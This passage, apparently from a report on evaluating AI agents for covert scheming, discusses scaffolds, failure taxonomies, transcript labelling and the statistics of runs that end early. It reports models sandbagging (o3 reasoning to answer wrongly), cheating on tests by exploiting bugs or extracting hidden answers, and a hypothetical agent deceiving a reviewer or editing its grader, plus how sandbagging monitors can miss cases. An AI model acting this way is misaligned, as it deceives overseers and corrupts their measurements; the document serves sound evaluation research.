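If the advice had no effect, each copy should have done better about equally often. The difference of 49 pairs suggests that advice improved the final result in about a quarter of cases. In most of the other cases, the agent may have lacked an ability it needed later in the task, or the advice may have been wrong for the problem. So a rescue is good evidence that a model has an ability, but a failed rescue is weaker evidence that it doesn't.

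The software's success also depended on the kind of failure. Overall, it resolved 92.6% of the invalid actions it detected but only 64% of the loops and stalls. In software repair, it resolved 34% of the loops and stalls. An agent that sends a badly formatted call often needs only a chance to correct it, but one that is stuck in a large program may not know what else to try.

Advice helps most when the agent receives it only after something has gone wrong, and keeping it in context all the time can cause new failures. When Ji and colleagues kept a fixed list of recovery lessons in the agent's context throughout a shopping task, its average reward fell from 0.364 to 0.296. In one case, the agent found a suitable product but kept comparing alternatives and never bought it.

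### Whose ability does a tuned scaffold measure?

If engineers keep improving a scaffold until the agent succeeds, the score may reflect their ability rather than the model's. In the leaderboard data, scaffolds made for a particular benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on one benchmark and 11 of 12 on another. Kapoor and colleagues found that a scaffold for a customer-service benchmark contained examples from the test, and they excluded its results. The scaffold that raised GPT-4.1 to 72% also did some of the agent's work, by keeping a record of where the agent had searched.

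Evaluators can partly answer this by checking what the scaffold contributes. A message that a file is damaged, or a list of the months the agent has closed, helps with almost any long task and doesn't tell the accounts agent how to act covertly. A prompt that describes the October opportunity and explains how to avoid the reviewer would supply much of the scheme. Evaluators can check that an improvement is general by developing it on ordinary tasks and then using it unchanged in the scheming test.

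How much tuning is appropriate also depends on the claim the test is meant to support. If a company wants to know whether the accounting assistant it sells can carry out a covert plan, it should test that assistant with its actual prompts, tools and memory. A failure caused by the scaffold is then a real result, but it applies only until the company changes the scaffold. Even an update that only improves error messages could let the agent reach an opportunity to scheme it had never reached before.

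A claim about the model itself requires testing it with a stronger scaffold, because other people can build one, especially when a developer releases the model's parameters or sells access to it. Other people may also be able to train the model further. In *Finding the Right Fit*, training one model through different scaffolds raised its score by 0.6 points in the scaffold made for it and by 22.6 points in Codex. Training could therefore remove most of the model's initial weakness in Codex.

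Someone who deliberately misuses an agent, such as a criminal attacking a network, will tune the whole scaffold for that purpose. With scheming, the company running the agent will not knowingly help it, for example by helping an accounting assistant deceive a reviewer. But the company will make the assistant better at finishing long jobs, recovering from errors and remembering its progress, and a scheming model could use all of those improvements. A reasonable capability test would therefore give the agent the best available support for the honest work and no help with hiding the second aim. Evaluators should also publish the result without the added support, as Cai and colleagues did, to show how much of the score depends on it.

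## Classifying failures from transcripts

Before evaluators improve a scaffold or repeat a run, they have to decide why the run failed and whether the cause was a limit of the model. To help with that decision, METR's 2024 guidelines for bringing out a model's full ability divide failures by how easily somebody could fix them.

### METR's three kinds of failure

A spurious failure is one that a little training, a small change to the scaffold or a bug fix would remove on nearly every kind of task. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, so it is unclear whether more effort would help. METR put "real" in quotation marks because the cause may still be a poor scaffold that would take a lot of work to improve. A tradeoff is a failure that has an easy fix for one kind of task, but the fix may make the agent worse at others.

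| What happens in the accounts test | METR's category |
|---|---|
| The agent stops in March with most of its tokens left | Spurious |
| The agent waits for approval, or writes instructions for a person to finish the books | Spurious |
| The agent refuses on ethical grounds | Spurious |
| Somebody sets the wrong token limit, and the run stops too soon | Spurious |
| The agent drops a workable approach after one error | Tradeoff |
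| The agent spends too long on an approach that is getting nowhere | Tradeoff |
| The agent checks each invoice so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Tradeoff |
| The agent can't compress what it needs from nine months of work into its context window | Real |

Giving up can be either a spurious failure or a tradeoff. Quitting the whole task with budget left is spurious, because continuing would help on almost any task. Dropping one approach too easily is a tradeoff, because an agent that never drops an approach will waste its budget on bad ones. METR splits loops in a similar way, counting a fixed habit of choosing the same useless action as spurious and pursuing an unpromising strategy for too long as a tradeoff.

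For faults in an agent's behaviour, METR gave three signs that a failure is spurious. An attentive person with no expertise in the subject could notice and correct it, a model such as GPT-4 could learn to identify it accurately, and the agent keeps erring in the same direction. For example, if an agent always assumes a task should be easier than it is, the failure is probably spurious. If it sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens an approach will use, METR counts the failure as real.

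A failure's category determines what evaluators do next. Under METR's guidelines, they develop the agent on practice tasks and then run it on separate test tasks. If a spurious failure appears in the test, they can fix the cause and rerun the task, patch the problem and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. They try to fix real failures during practice but accept any that remain in the test. They can handle a tradeoff in either of these ways.

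Counting a spurious failure as a success is a cautious way to avoid underestimating a model, but in a scheming test it would credit an agent that quit in March with a covert act it never attempted. Rerunning or continuing the run is more informative, because the agent may then reach October. METR also treats it as a warning sign if a score falls significantly after evaluators exclude or repeat runs, since an evaluator who wanted a low score could get one by choosing which runs to exclude.

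METR warned that it had not yet run a full evaluation with this method or tested whether the categories are natural groups that behave as expected. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". The experiments in the previous section give the categories mixed support. Advice during a run fixed badly formatted actions far more often than it fixed loops. But GPT-5.4 still finished nothing when its scaffold stopped it from quitting early, so an early stop that looks spurious may hide a real failure.

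### Later taxonomies

Later researchers have mostly classified failures by what the agent did. MAST (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) has 14 failure types and was designed for multi-agent systems. *CLI-Universe* (2026) applied a scheme of nine types to failed runs on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) derived its own types for the same benchmark. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, September 2026) proposed ten types, grouped into reasoning, control flow and action.

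| Scheme | Types related to stopping and looping | Frequency or accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MAST | Premature termination; not knowing when to stop; step repetition | 6.2%, 12.4% and 15.7% of failures; a model's labels matched experts' with 94% accuracy |
| Nine types in *CLI-Universe* | Loops, as a form of execution failure | Leading models failed mostly at verification, a 32-billion-parameter model mostly at execution |
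| *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies* | Premature termination; stalls that end in a timeout with no error message | Types serve as criteria for a model-based judge |
| Bi and colleagues | Premature termination; missed termination; step loop | Ordinary model judges named the right type in 18–21% of runs, the paper's own method in 42–46% |

The frequencies for MAST come from its original data, and *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists the same figures. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) gives the accuracy figure and a kappa of 0.77. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. *Ask Your Advisor* also applied MAST to its own failed runs and found 87.5% exact agreement on the main label.

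Bi and colleagues got much lower accuracy on a different kind of test. They inserted a failure into each of a set of successful runs, which produced 303 runs with a known cause of failure. They used roughly equal numbers of each failure type, so their data can't show how common each type is in practice. When GPT-4o or GPT-5.1 read a whole run at once, it found the exact step that caused the failure less than 4% of the time. The paper's method, which converts the run into a structured graph and then checks for each failure type separately, scored 42–46% under a lenient rule that counts a run as correct if any of the predicted types is right.

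These results are compatible, because agreeing on a label is easier than finding a cause. Two readers may both label a run "premature termination" when the agent stopped because it had misread a file 200 steps earlier. Bi and colleagues found a related problem in an older dataset, whose annotators had generally marked the first mistake. Bi and colleagues instead looked for the mistake that best explained the outcome, and their method, run with GPT-5.1, often chose a later step in the same chain of errors.

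The same label can also cover different events. Wang and colleagues point out that MAST's "premature termination" amounts to running out of resources when a budget forced the stop, so the label could apply to both the agent that quit in March and the agent that ran out of tokens in August. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies* includes a type that may be especially useful for safety tests, "defensive pivoting", in which an agent subtly shifts from attacking a system to defending it. Such an agent may look busy and competent while avoiding its assigned task, much as it would in a soft refusal.

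Information loss during compaction can also be common. *Meta-Task* (2026) classified 146 failed command-line runs and attributed 47.3% of them to summaries that omitted important constraints. This fits METR's view that compressing a long history is a serious difficulty, though a better summarising method might prevent some of these failures. The percentage excludes timeouts and infrastructure errors, so it is not a share of all lost runs.

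### From transcripts to labels

Dubois and colleagues describe how to turn transcripts into data that evaluators can count. Evaluators first read a random sample to see what ordinary runs look like. They can add runs that hit a limit, successes that took suspiciously few steps, and tasks where repeated attempts gave very different results. They can cover more runs by reading only the start and end of some transcripts.

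They then write a rubric, a set of rules for assigning labels. Kirgis and colleagues recommend starting with a broad question and narrowing it to conditions a reader can check. In the accounts test, "Did the agent give up?" might become "Did the agent submit its report with at least one month open and more than a tenth of its budget left?"

Once the rubric is clear, a language model can label the remaining runs. Dubois and colleagues advise asking it to cite the relevant passage, because models sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript. Long runs may need to be split into parts. An "other" label lets the model flag cases that the rubric doesn't cover. In one trial, the labelling model sometimes continued the hacking task in the transcript instead of grading it.

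People then label a sample of runs, preferably ones not used to write the rubric, without seeing the model's answers. The sample has to include runs in which the model found nothing, or evaluators won't discover what it missed. *Failure as a Process* (2026) relies more on people. A model helped label its failed Terminal-Bench runs, which came from seven leading models in three scaffolds, but people made the final decisions.

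Dubois and colleagues tried the method on refusals in hacking tests. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed many of them, so they asked a model to sort runs into no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and critical refusal. On 400 samples, its labels were 99.0% accurate. While checking the labels, the researchers also found agents that had abandoned the task as unsolvable, and they widened "indirect refusal" to include them. A model can therefore apply such a label almost perfectly without distinguishing agents that were unwilling to do the task from those that thought it was impossible.

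Refusals are also easier to label than most failures, because the evidence is often a sentence in the transcript. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave three more judge models the same final answers, correct answers and failure definitions, and the judges disagreed about the detailed causes. They didn't see the steps that led to each answer, so their disagreement is a reason both to supply the full transcript and to use more than one judge.

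Finally, evaluators compare how often each label appears in successful and failed runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* found repeated steps in 71% of Gemini 3 Flash's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. An evaluator who read only the failed runs might have blamed repetition for most of them. Even a behavior that is more common in failed runs may not cause the failures. Evaluators need an experiment to show that it does, such as the comparison of assisted and unaided copies in the previous section.

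### The airline case

Kirgis and colleagues used this approach to check a customer-service benchmark, τ-Bench Airline. A simulated customer asks for changes to a booking, and the agent has to help while following the airline's written policy. The score is the chance that an agent succeeds in all five attempts at a task. The 13 agents averaged 20.8%.

The researchers looked first at tasks with success rates below 5% and tasks where more capable agents did relatively worse, because a faulty task can cause either pattern. Their rubric asked whether the agent had obeyed the policy, whether it had reasonably followed the customer's instructions, and whether a fault in the task best explained the failure. A task counted as flawed only if all three answers were yes. Two models applied the rubric, and the researchers checked each task by hand.

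Of the 50 tasks, 25 were judged to be flawed. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbade. Eight had ambiguous instructions. The other eight had database or grading errors, including one where the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed only the price.

Removing the flawed tasks, which made up half the total, raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%. The agents must therefore have averaged only about 1.6% on the flawed tasks, scoring almost all zeros regardless of their ability.

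The corrected score doesn't show how the agents would have done on repaired versions of the 25 tasks. The researchers also began with tasks that had very low scores, so removing them would have raised the average even if some of the judgements were wrong. That is less of a worry because an independent check by Amazon flagged 24 tasks, 20 of them among the 25.

The models flagged too many tasks as flawed. GPT-5 identified 23 of the 25 flawed tasks but also flagged 12 sound ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified 24 and wrongly flagged nine. Evaluators relying on GPT-5 alone would have discarded 70% of the benchmark. In a scheming test, the same tendency would lead evaluators to dismiss real failures as accidents.

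Other benchmarks also have flawed tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) found that 28 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, about a third, needed repair. In 57% of those, the grader didn't match the instructions. One grader required a database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, a requirement missing from the instructions. Grading rules can also fail good work on sound tasks. Kirgis and colleagues cite overly strict numerical ranges that lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on a scientific computing benchmark by 17%.

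### METR's estimates with and without flawed tasks

A few bad tasks can noticeably lower an estimate of what an agent can do. While evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR read many failed runs and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or assumed tools the agent didn't have. Excluding them raised METR's estimate of the model's time horizon on software tasks, at 50% reliability, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. It also raised the earlier estimate for GPT-5 by about 28%, from 2 hours 17 minutes to nearly three hours.

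Seven of 170 tasks had therefore changed both estimates by more than a quarter. The change was small compared with the statistical uncertainty, which ran from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It also affected both models equally, so the comparison between them hardly changed. METR called the procedure highly biased because it had investigated only failed runs. The procedure would have missed a faulty task that let agents pass too easily. METR expected removing other spurious failures to raise the estimate somewhat further, but not enough to alter its conclusions about risk.

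Bad tasks matter more when evaluators want to measure high reliability. METR (2026) gives the example of a benchmark where broken or mislabelled tasks cap scores at 98%. The task length that a model completes 99% of the time would then be measured as zero for every model, however capable.

### A coding sheet for covert tasks

General taxonomies record how a run failed but not whether the agent reached the covert part. For a scheming test, evaluators could also record four facts about each run: the last stage the agent passed, the reason the run ended, the share of the budget left, and whether the agent attempted the covert act. The table lists these facts for six runs of the accounts test.

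| Run | Last stage passed | Reason for ending | Budget left | Attempt made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Agent submitted after March | 75% | No |
| 2 | None | Token limit, during a loop | 0% | No |
| 3 | None | Token limit, during useful work | 0% | No |
| 4 | Keep working | Agent submitted after December | 4% | No |
| 5 | Notice | Agent submitted after December | 4% | No |
| 6 | Try | Agent submitted after December | 4% | Yes |

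Runs 2 and 3 both hit the token limit, but a larger budget would probably help only the agent in Run 3. The reason for ending should therefore come with a short note on what the agent was doing.

Software can fill in much of the sheet. Dubois and colleagues note that programs can extract submissions and limit hits from well-structured logs, and the scaffold usually records how many tokens the agent used. A list of reasons a run ended should have separate entries for a submitted answer, a message without a tool call, an open refusal, each kind of limit, a crash and a stop by the evaluators.

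The other two entries need judgement, and a strict rule helps. An attempt could mean at least one action that would advance the second aim if it worked. A plan alone in the agent's reasoning would count as noticing but not trying. If an agent acts without mentioning the opportunity, the coder should record an attempt, since agents sometimes take covert actions without mentioning them in their reasoning. If the action might instead be an honest mistake that happens to serve the second aim, the coder should write "unclear" and cite the message so that someone else can check it.

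Coders should fill in the sheet before they see the score. Otherwise they may look for excuses when a capable model fails, or accept a zero too readily when they expected one.

### Giving up, refusal and sandbagging

An agent that stops with budget left may have run out of ideas, may object to the task, or may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). For a claim about capability, evaluators can often treat giving up and refusal alike, because METR counts both as spurious failures and recommends fixing them. But prompting a sandbagging agent to continue may only give it more time to fail. Sandbagging also hides an ability from evaluators, which is itself covert behaviour, so an evaluator who recorded it as an ordinary early stop would miss the main finding.

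The clearest evidence comes from the agent's written reasoning. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's model o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should answer incorrectly. In another run, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly. The outcomes alone would not have shown this reasoning in either run.

METR looked for such reasoning in 81 transcripts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. People read 30 of them, and a monitor based on GPT-5 checked the other 51. The monitor flagged seven runs, but people reviewed them and found that all seven were false alarms. In an earlier test, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. If it caught real cases at the same rate and its misses were independent, it would have a 99% chance of catching at least one of three real cases.

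Those conditions may not hold, because an agent might sandbag without writing down its intention, or write about it less plainly than in the artificial examples. The monitor could then miss every case for the same reason. METR thought the model could easily recognise the tasks as tests, and described its own evidence as weak. It therefore also relied on the model's results fitting earlier trends, and on OpenAI's assurance that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes the same combination of monitoring and developer assurances for GPT-5.

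Evaluators can learn more by rerunning the accounts task with the same unreadable statement but without the second aim. If the agent quits equally often in both versions, the damaged file is a better explanation than an objection to the covert act. If it quits only when the second aim is present, it is probably refusing or sandbagging. An open objection points to refusal, but when the agent stops without objecting, a soft refusal and sandbagging can produce identical transcripts. An agent that suspects a test in both versions might underperform in both, which would look like ordinary giving up.

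METR also suggests checking the procedure on a "password-locked" model, which developers train to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Since the evaluators know the ability is present, they can see whether their procedure mistakes it for a missing one. If the procedure passes, that would be encouraging but not conclusive, because a model that hides an ability without being trained to may behave differently.

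### When evaluators count cheating as success

Transcripts can also show that a score is too high. In June 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. Some of the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs with cheating.

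| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Estimate lies beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR didn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success credits the model with software skills it may not have used. Counting it as failure, METR's standard method, can produce a false negative, because an agent that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the work honestly. Discarding the cheating runs avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, which makes the highest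 estimate implausible.

A few cheating runs can change a time-horizon estimate substantially. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, its monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and people confirmed 14. Marking those 14 as failures lowered the estimate from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. Counting successful cheats as legitimate and also removing the seven flawed tasks would have given about 5 hours 15 minutes, nearly twice METR's main estimate.

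Without reading transcripts, evaluators may not notice cheating. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its old test logs with a model-based tool. It found four cases in which a model had solved a hacking challenge by finding a published solution online, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. In another test, GPT-4o was supposed to take down a server by exploiting a particular software flaw, but it flooded the server with random data instead. People confirmed every successful case CAISI reported, but it warns that the tool may have missed others. Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common. Every model in one comparison tried to guess at least one answer, and none of the guesses worked.

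Cheating is harder to define in a scheming test because deception may be the ability being tested. If the accounts agent alters the reviewer's log so that no warning appears, it has carried out a covert strategy within the scenario, and the evaluators should count it. If it finds the grading program and changes its own score, that isn't evidence that it could have deceived the reviewer. It may still be evidence that the agent can act covertly against the evaluators, so they should record it separately. Before the first run, they can list which systems belong to the scenario and which belong to the test, to avoid arguing about such cases afterwards.

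## Estimating how much ability lost runs can hide

Once evaluators have recorded which runs reached an attempt, they can estimate how much ability a score of zero might hide. Let *a* be the share of runs in which the agent attempts the covert act, and *s* the share of those attempts that succeed. The test observes a success rate of *a* × *s*. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no success in *n* runs is

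(1 − *as*)^*n*

### How often a test misses a capable agent

Suppose the accounts agent gets as far as a covert attempt in only 10% of its runs, and succeeds in 30% of those attempts. (These figures are invented, like all those for the accounts test.) It then succeeds in 3% of its runs, so the chance that it never succeeds in 50 runs is 0.97^50, or about 22%. If it made an attempt in every run, that chance would be 0.7^50, or about 2 in 100 million.

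| Share of runs that reach an attempt | Chance of no success in 10 runs | Chance of no success in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | About 2 in 100 million |
| 50% | 20% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 74% | 22% |
| 2% | 94% | 74% |

Readers can seldom work out *a* from a published evaluation. In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) audited 102 agent-safety evaluations and found that 79 did not separate running out of budget from failing. An average can also hide large differences between agent configurations. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 19.3% of runs ran out of budget overall, but on three of the four tasks the share of runs that finished ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how the agent was configured.

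The formula assumes that the result of one run doesn't help predict the next, but it often does. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a finding that when a model repeated one of METR's software tasks, all its runs had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent.

When an agent reaches an attempt in only some scenarios, evaluators are more likely to see a success if they spread their runs across scenarios. Suppose the accounts test has ten scenarios, and the agent always reaches an attempt in one and never in the other nine. Evaluators who run each scenario five times have about a 17% chance of seeing no success. If they instead pick one scenario at random and run it 50 times, the chance of seeing no success is 90%.

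### What zero successes allow

An agent's success rate can be above zero even if none of its runs succeeded. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of this with a simple rule. If a complication has not occurred in *n* operations, and *n* is more than 30, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is about 3/*n*. The exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the complication rate at which there would be a 5% chance of *n* operations in a row without one.

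For 50 runs, the limit is 5.8%. This limit applies to *a* × *s*, the rate at which the agent passes the whole test. It applies to *s* alone only if every run reached an attempt. If only five runs did, the evaluators have seen five failed attempts, and the limit on *s* is 45%.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper 95% limit on *s* |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 0 | None |

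To show that *s* is below 1%, evaluators would need 299 attempts without a success. If one run in ten reaches an attempt, that takes nearly 3,000 runs.

An upper limit differs from a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should use what they already know about a rare event, and that deliberately cautious limits can backfire when people base later decisions on them. An evaluator who began by treating every value of *s* as equally likely would expect a success rate of about 14% after five failures. If the same model had completed most short covert tasks, a higher guess would be reasonable.

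### How task length lowers the attempt rate

In the earlier example of early stopping, the agent has a constant chance *h* of stopping at each step. If the opportunity comes at step 200 and the agent always tries once it gets there, *a* is (1 − *h*)^200, which is 13% for *h* = 1% and 67% for *h* = 0.2%. With *s* = 30%, the agent scores in 4% of runs at the higher stopping rate and 20% at the lower one.

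The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a similar model for whole tasks in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured in the time a human would need. The success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer. An agent's half-life is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and on a task twice that long it would succeed a quarter of the time.

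The model predicts that the length an agent can complete 80% of the time is about a third of its half-life. Kwa and colleagues had measured it as four to six times shorter than the 50% length, so agents did worse on short tasks than a constant rate implies. In February 2026, after seeing a new analysis of METR's data, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. The new curve for success on a task of length *t* was

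exp(−(*t*/*λ*)^*k*)

where *λ* sets the scale. The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1, falls during the task if *k* is lower, and rises if *k* is higher. Every model had a *k* below 1, typically about 0.6. If the same were true of stopping, a rate measured over the first steps would make late opportunities look harder to reach than they are.

But Zhao proved that a curve of this kind can't show whether the rate falls within a task, because tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose half the accounts scenarios contain a damaged file, and runs in them have a 2% chance of stopping at each step, while runs in the other half have a 0.1% chance. The rate is constant in every scenario, but it appears to fall across all surviving runs because most runs with damaged files end early. About 42% of all runs reach step 200, but an evaluator who put the average rate of 1.05% into the formula would expect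 only 12%.

Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish between the two explanations. In Zhao's model, if the rate is constant, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task. If both succeed more often than that, the rate rises during the task. Zhao applied this test to two releases of METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For all five leading models in the older release, the results pointed to a rising rate.

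Results from the newer release were less clear. In the main analysis, the results for nine of its ten leading models suggested a rising rate, but none did when Zhao used only tasks for which METR had timed people. The conclusions also depend on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, and a rising rate might only mean that difficulty increases faster with task length for agents than for humans.

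A constant rate is therefore a convenient first guess, but evaluators of a scheming test can improve on it because their logs record when each run ended. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) models agents that could end an episode by making a claim, and lets the chance of a claim differ at each of 20 steps. For the accounts test, evaluators could estimate the chance of stopping at each step by dividing the number of runs that stop there by the number still going. They could then multiply the chances of continuing at each step up to October to estimate how likely a run is to get that far.

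### Runs that hit a limit

A run is censored if a limit cuts it off before its outcome is known. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) measures how many interactions an agent needs to succeed, and for a censored run it records the limit instead. The true number is at least that large, if the agent could have succeeded at all.

Suppose a test gives agents an opportunity to scheme at step 200. In 100 runs, 40 agents give up during the first 100 steps and 30 hit the token limit at step 100. Of the remaining 30, ten give up later and 20 reach the opportunity, so the observed share reaching it is 20%. If the runs cut off by the limit would have gone the same way as the 30 that continued, then without the limit two-thirds of the 60 runs still going at step 100 would have reached the opportunity, or 40% of all runs.

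That calculation is valid only if hitting the limit doesn't predict how the rest of the run would have gone. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats this condition as met for step limits that evaluators fix in advance. It excludes runs that ended because the software could not read the agent's output, since those failures may be related to how well the agent was doing. A rule that stops runs when they look hopeless violates the condition for the same reason.

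Token limits need more care than step limits. In the example, the 30 censored agents had used up their tokens by step 100, while the others still had enough for another 100 steps. Some of the 30 may have been rereading long files or looping, so 40% is probably too high.

Evaluators should also check what the agent did before it hit the limit. *Benchmarks as Software* graded the state agents left behind when they timed out, and 11.8% of those runs passed. An accounts agent could likewise have completed its covert act in October and run out of tokens in November.

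### Why discarding lost runs also misleads

Agents often get stuck for reasons that also make them less likely to succeed, so dropping the lost runs and reporting only the success rate among attempts can be inaccurate. That rate would be accurate if runs were lost at random. Suppose evaluators run 25 easy and 25 hard versions of the accounts test.

| Version | Runs | Attempts | Successes | Success rate among attempts |
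|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Hard | 25 | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Both | 50 | 25 | 11 | 44% |

If every run had reached an attempt and the success rate on each version had stayed the same, the agent would have succeeded in 35% of runs. Dropping the lost runs gives 44% because most attempts came from the easy version. Counting the lost runs as failures gives 22%. Evaluators could correct for this by weighting the versions equally, but only if they know what made some runs harder. Often they didn't record the cause, such as a poor plan the agent made at the start.

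*K-Bench* (2026) shows that some models can lose far more runs than others. It gave nine models 178 requests from scientists, and 16.1% of the 1,602 runs ended before the agent finished, mostly because the context window was full. Two models lost more than half their runs and two lost none. Excluding the lost runs would have raised the scores of some of the weakest models. Window size didn't explain the difference in losses. Two models had identical windows, but one lost none of its runs and the other lost 52.8%. The model that lost more filled its window faster and often made unproductive tool calls.

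None of the runs that broke off satisfied a majority of the judges. That doesn't prove they would have failed if they had continued, because the judges scored only what the agents delivered. But for seven of the nine models, runs with more turns tended to score lower, which suggests that agents in long runs were often stuck.

The success rate among attempts can also underestimate how well the agent would have done in the lost runs, so evaluators can't treat it as a ceiling. An agent that checks every invoice may run out of tokens more often than a careless one, and the same care might help it avoid the reviewer.

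### The widest bounds and how to narrow them

Evaluators can calculate the lowest and highest possible success rates without assuming anything about the lost runs. In the test with 50 runs and five failed attempts, 45 runs were lost. The success rate is 0% if all 45 would have failed and 90% if all 45 would have succeeded. The gap between the two rates equals the share of lost runs.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, calls this problem partial identification, because the data and credible assumptions narrow the answer to a range but not to a single number. He argues that researchers should report the range, since a precise figure based on a doubtful assumption is less credible. It is very unlikely that all 45 lost runs would have succeeded, but evaluators who claim a much lower maximum should state the assumption behind it.

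Repeating the same runs produces more attempts, which tightens the limit on *s* for runs that reach an attempt, but it doesn't shrink this range if the agent keeps losing 90% of runs. Repeats also show whether losses are scattered or always occur in the same scenarios. If every scenario produces some attempts, evaluators have less reason to worry that they are seeing only the easy scenarios. Evaluators should decide in advance what to repeat, because Zhao found that choosing reruns by task difficulty can bias the estimates.

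A larger budget narrows the range only for runs that a limit cut off. AISI found that fixed budgets cut off the longest tasks first, so a larger budget may help most when the opportunity comes late in a run. Suppose 30 of the 45 lost runs hit the token limit and the other 15 ended because the agent gave up. The evaluators let the 30 continue. Of these, 20 reach an attempt and four succeed. Four of the 50 runs have then succeeded and 25 are still lost, so the range is 8% to 58%.

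Starting runs at a later stage can save the most effort. If evaluators start the accounts agent in October, with nine months already closed, it may reach an attempt nearly every time. With *s* = 30%, ten such runs have only a 3% chance of all failing. If only one in ten runs from January reached an attempt, evaluators would need about 117 of them to get the same assurance.

Starting an agent partway through a task can still lead evaluators to underestimate it. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) split ten tasks into milestones. They started agents at each milestone as if the earlier ones were complete, then multiplied the success rates to estimate the rate for a full run. When a full run counted as a success only if the agent had passed every milestone in order, the estimates were accurate for nine of the ten tasks.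 When only the final answer mattered, the estimates were consistently too low, and seven of the ten true success rates lay outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval. The milestones described only one route, and agents sometimes found others. Similarly, an accounts agent that starts in October has had no chance to prepare in June.

How much such a test can show also depends on how often the agent can try after deployment. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) analysed a published record in which a model failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. They asked how many attempts at individual milestones a deployed agent could make before they could no longer rule out, at 97.5% confidence, a greater than 1% chance of it completing the task.

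The record covers 185 tries if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only ten if the agent keeps its progress. An accounting assistant that saves each closed month is closer to the second case, so the good memory that helps it finish honest work also weakens the assurance from a record of zeros. Both figures assume that the deployed agent does no better at any milestone than it did from the prepared starting points, which the test can't check.

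### How missed detections delay a warning

Developers test successive models partly to get an early warning, but if lost runs hide an ability, they may not discover it until they test a later model. Suppose a developer releases a model every four months and tests each one with ten runs. Each model makes a covert attempt in only 10% of runs and succeeds in 30% of those attempts. Each test then has a 74% chance of missing the ability, so on average the developer clears 2.8 models, over about 11 months, before seeing a success. If every run reached an attempt, the average would be 0.03 models. The delay would be shorter if later models were more capable or persistent, and longer if the same obstacle stopped each of them.

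Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, developed a general theory of such delays. They place dangerous capabilities on a single scale of severity and give the tests a detection rate at each level. The estimate of a model's capability is the highest level that any test detects, so it can be too low but never too high. If the detection rate is a constant *r* and the model has passed a danger threshold by a distance *d*, the chance that no test has detected the crossing is

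exp(−*rd*)

The estimate settles at about 1/*r* below the true level, so halving the detection rate doubles the error.

In one of Bova and colleagues' illustrations, capability rises by one level per time step. The higher of two detection rates gives an expected delay of 0.5 steps in noticing that a model has crossed the threshold. A rate one quarter as high gives an expected delay of 1.5 steps and a just under 10% chance of never noticing. If testing becomes very weak soon after the threshold, the chance of never noticing is about 10% with the higher initial rate and 40% with the lower one.

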